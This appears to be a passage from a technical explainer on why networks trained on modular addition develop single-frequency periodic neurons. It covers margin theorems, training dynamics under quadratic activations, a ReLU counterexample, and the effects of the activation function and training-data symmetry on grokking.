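A network can fit the training pairs, or even the whole addition table, without periodic weights. The exact network that Morwani and colleagues built with two neurons per table cell spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, and the same construction would work just as well for a table of random numbers.

This network needs much larger weights than a periodic one to achieve the same margin, the smallest gap between the right answer's logit and the best wrong one. To compare the two, Morwani and colleagues take the length of each neuron's weight vector (the square root of the sum of its 3p squared weights), cube the lengths, add them up and take the cube root. When this total size is 1, the largest possible margin is

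√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

or 0.00029 for p = 97. The network that stores individual cells has a margin of 2/(3√3 · p²), or 0.000041, even with the best balance between its input and output weights. That is about one seventh of the maximum.

Most of the difference comes from spreading the power over many frequencies. A neuron's average contribution to the margin over all input pairs is proportional to the product of its three wave heights at each frequency, summed over all frequencies (assuming the phases fit). If its power is split equally among m frequencies, each height falls by a factor of √m and each product by m√m. The m products then add up to 1/√m of what a single frequency would contribute, or about 1/6.9 for m = 48.

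### The margin explanation

Morwani and colleagues proved that only networks of single-frequency neurons that obey the phase-sum rule reach the largest possible margin. Their theorem assumes the quadratic activation, no biases, an odd prime p, all p² pairs in the training set, at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the measure of size above. A theorem by Wei and colleagues links this result to training. If a network minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on its size, its margin relative to its size approaches the maximum as the penalty approaches zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds such a network.

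The proof is possible because it measures a network's size by the sum of the cubes of its neurons' sizes. A quadratic neuron's output grows with the cube of its size, so eight neurons of half the size can replace one neuron without changing this sum. This replacement would double the sum of squares, which ordinary weight decay penalises, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary weight decay. When Morwani and colleagues trained a network with the theorem's penalty, its margin approached the predicted maximum.

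### The race between frequencies

He and colleagues explain how a neuron comes to have a single frequency during training. At the start, each of its lists is a mixture of all frequencies. Let U and W be the heights of its input and output waves at one frequency, and D the amount by which twice the input phase differs from the output phase. While the weights are very small, these quantities change at the rates

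rate of U = 2p · U · W · cos D

rate of W = p · U² · cos D

rate of D = −p · (4W + U²/W) · sin D

(He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their equations for the two separate phases give a plus.)

In the training equations, each frequency in a neuron grows independently of the others. A frequency grows faster when its amplitude is larger and its phase error is smaller. He et al. prove that if all frequencies start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest phase error very probably comes to dominate the neuron. Their experiments show that a larger starting amplitude also helps, but the proof doesn't cover unequal amplitudes. The proof also assumes the quadratic activation, shared input weights, an odd prime p, training on the full addition table, very small starting weights and continuous-time gradient descent on cross-entropy.

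Small differences at the start matter because the growth is faster than exponential. Once the phases fit and U has settled at √2 times W, W grows at a rate of 2p · W², which would make it infinite in a finite time. If one frequency's wave starts 10% taller than another's, the shorter wave will have grown only 11-fold by the time the taller one would reach infinity. In a real network, growth slows once the outputs are no longer small, but smaller starting weights give the taller wave a larger lead by then.

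He and colleagues use the same small-weight approximation to show that minimising cross-entropy early in training amounts to maximising the average gap between the right answer's logit and the mean of all the logits. Early training therefore favours the kind of neuron that appears in a maximum-margin network. Kunin and colleagues give a reason why neurons can settle on a frequency before they affect the output. A small quadratic neuron's direction changes at a rate proportional to its size, but its size grows at a rate proportional to its size squared, which is slower while the neuron is small.

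Both explanations assume training on the full table, so neither directly covers grokking, where part of the table is missing.

### A neuron that doesn't settle on one frequency

Training on modular addition does not always produce single-frequency neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on the full table with cross-entropy and no weight decay. One neuron can't solve the task, but its weights could still approach a single frequency. It was an open problem whether they almost surely do so whenever the neuron is active (has a positive total) for at least one input pair at the start of training. Memana proved that the answer is no for every prime p of at least 5.

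The construction makes the neuron active only for the pair (0, 0). Both input lists start at ε/2 in position 0 and at −B everywhere else, with B greater than ε/2. The total for (0, 0) is ε, and all other totals are negative, so ReLU outputs 0 for those pairs and they contribute no gradient to the weights. The output list starts at −A for the answer 0 and at 0 for the other answers. The correct answer for (0, 0) is 0, so the neuron lowers the correct answer's logit.

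Gradient descent can reduce this error by correcting the output weights or by reducing the neuron's total, and it does both at once. Let s be the total, and g the amount by which the right answer's output weight lies below the others. Throughout this process, the quantity

g² − p · s² / (2(p − 1))

stays constant. If it is positive at the start, g can't reach 0 before s does. The total therefore reaches 0 while the output weights are still wrong. The neuron is then inactive for every pair, has no gradient, and never changes again.

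For example, when p = 5, training can start with both input lists at 0.1, −1, −1, −1, −1 and the output list at −1, 0, 0, 0, 0. It ends with input lists of 0, −1, −1, −1, −1 and an output list of about −0.990, −0.003, −0.003, −0.003, −0.003. In each list, all entries but one are equal, so every nonzero frequency has the same power. For p = 97, such a list has 1/48 of its nonconstant power at each nonzero frequency, and this equal split gives the lowest possible IPR.

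The same thing happens from all sufficiently similar starting weights, so it has positive probability when the weights start as independent normal random numbers. This refutes "almost surely", but the probability can be tiny. The neuron is active for a pair (a, b) when u(a) is greater than −v(b). All interleavings of the p values of u with the p values of −v are equally likely, and only one makes exactly one pair active. Its probability is 1 in 252 for p = 5 and about 1 in 10⁵⁷ for p = 97. The theorem doesn't estimate how often a single neuron misses a pure frequency from more typical starting weights.

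In an appendix adapted from a draft by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, Memana gives a second example, where the right answer's output weight starts above the others and the neuron stays active. The total for (0, 0) grows without limit, the loss on this pair approaches 0, and every other pair remains at the level of guessing. The neuron has memorised one cell of the table, and its power is again spread evenly over all frequencies.

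Neither example contradicts the two explanations above. The margin theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) quadratic neurons and describes the best network, not the path of training. The competition between frequencies doesn't require many neurons, because each neuron evolves separately while the weights are small. Small starting weights don't rule out the first example either, since dividing all its weights by 1,000 leaves the same single pair active. The decisive difference is the activation function. A quadratic neuron responds to negative totals as well as positive ones, so all p² pairs contribute to its gradient, which separates the frequencies in the equations of He and colleagues. With ReLU, almost all of the pairs can contribute nothing to the gradient.

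Both of Memana's examples need an activation that is exactly 0 over a whole range of totals. The problem remains open for activations such as softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive.

### Odd activations and missing mirror pairs

Departures from the pattern also occur in wider networks. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, Salah and Yevick (2024) trained networks with cross-entropy and found that some neurons had non-periodic output weights even though the network had grokked, for example with p = 27. In their view, this appears to contradict Gromov's account. But they didn't remove these neurons to test whether the network needed them. Swaroop's networks also contained neurons without a clear wave, and those neurons mattered little with ReLU.

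The experiments with activations show a clearer limit. Networks with the odd activation t³ didn't grok, while networks with the even activation |t³| did. A cubic network could do modular addition with a suitable constant in its totals, but training didn't find such a solution. With the activation t + a · t², networks grokked sooner when a was larger, which makes sense because the linear part only produces unwanted terms.

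Salah and Yevick's conclusion that rapid grokking requires an even activation is too strong. ReLU isn't even, and Swaroop's networks learned the task with tanh, an odd activation, though they had biases that could supply a constant term.

The choice of training pairs also affects the result. Salah and Yevick kept only pairs whose second number was at least as large as the first, so they kept (3, 4) but not (4, 3). With p = 53, accuracy on unseen pairs levelled off at 85% when they trained on half of the remaining pairs. The network generalised fully when they trained on 80% of them.

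Having less data only partly explains why accuracy falls short of 100% on the reduced table. With p = 75, half of the reduced table has about as many pairs as half of the full table for p = 53, but accuracy was still below 100%. The reduced table also covers the numbers unevenly. For p = 53, the number 52 occurs as the first input only in the pair (52, 52). If that pair is not in the training set, the network has no data to learn its first-input weights for 52.

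Shared input weights avoid this problem, because they make the network give the same answer for (3, 4) and (4, 3). But they also make accuracy on unseen pairs misleading. In the grokking run of He and colleagues, which trained on 75% of the table, the network reached about 70% on the test pairs while it was still only memorising, because it correctly answered exactly the test pairs whose mirror images were in the training set.
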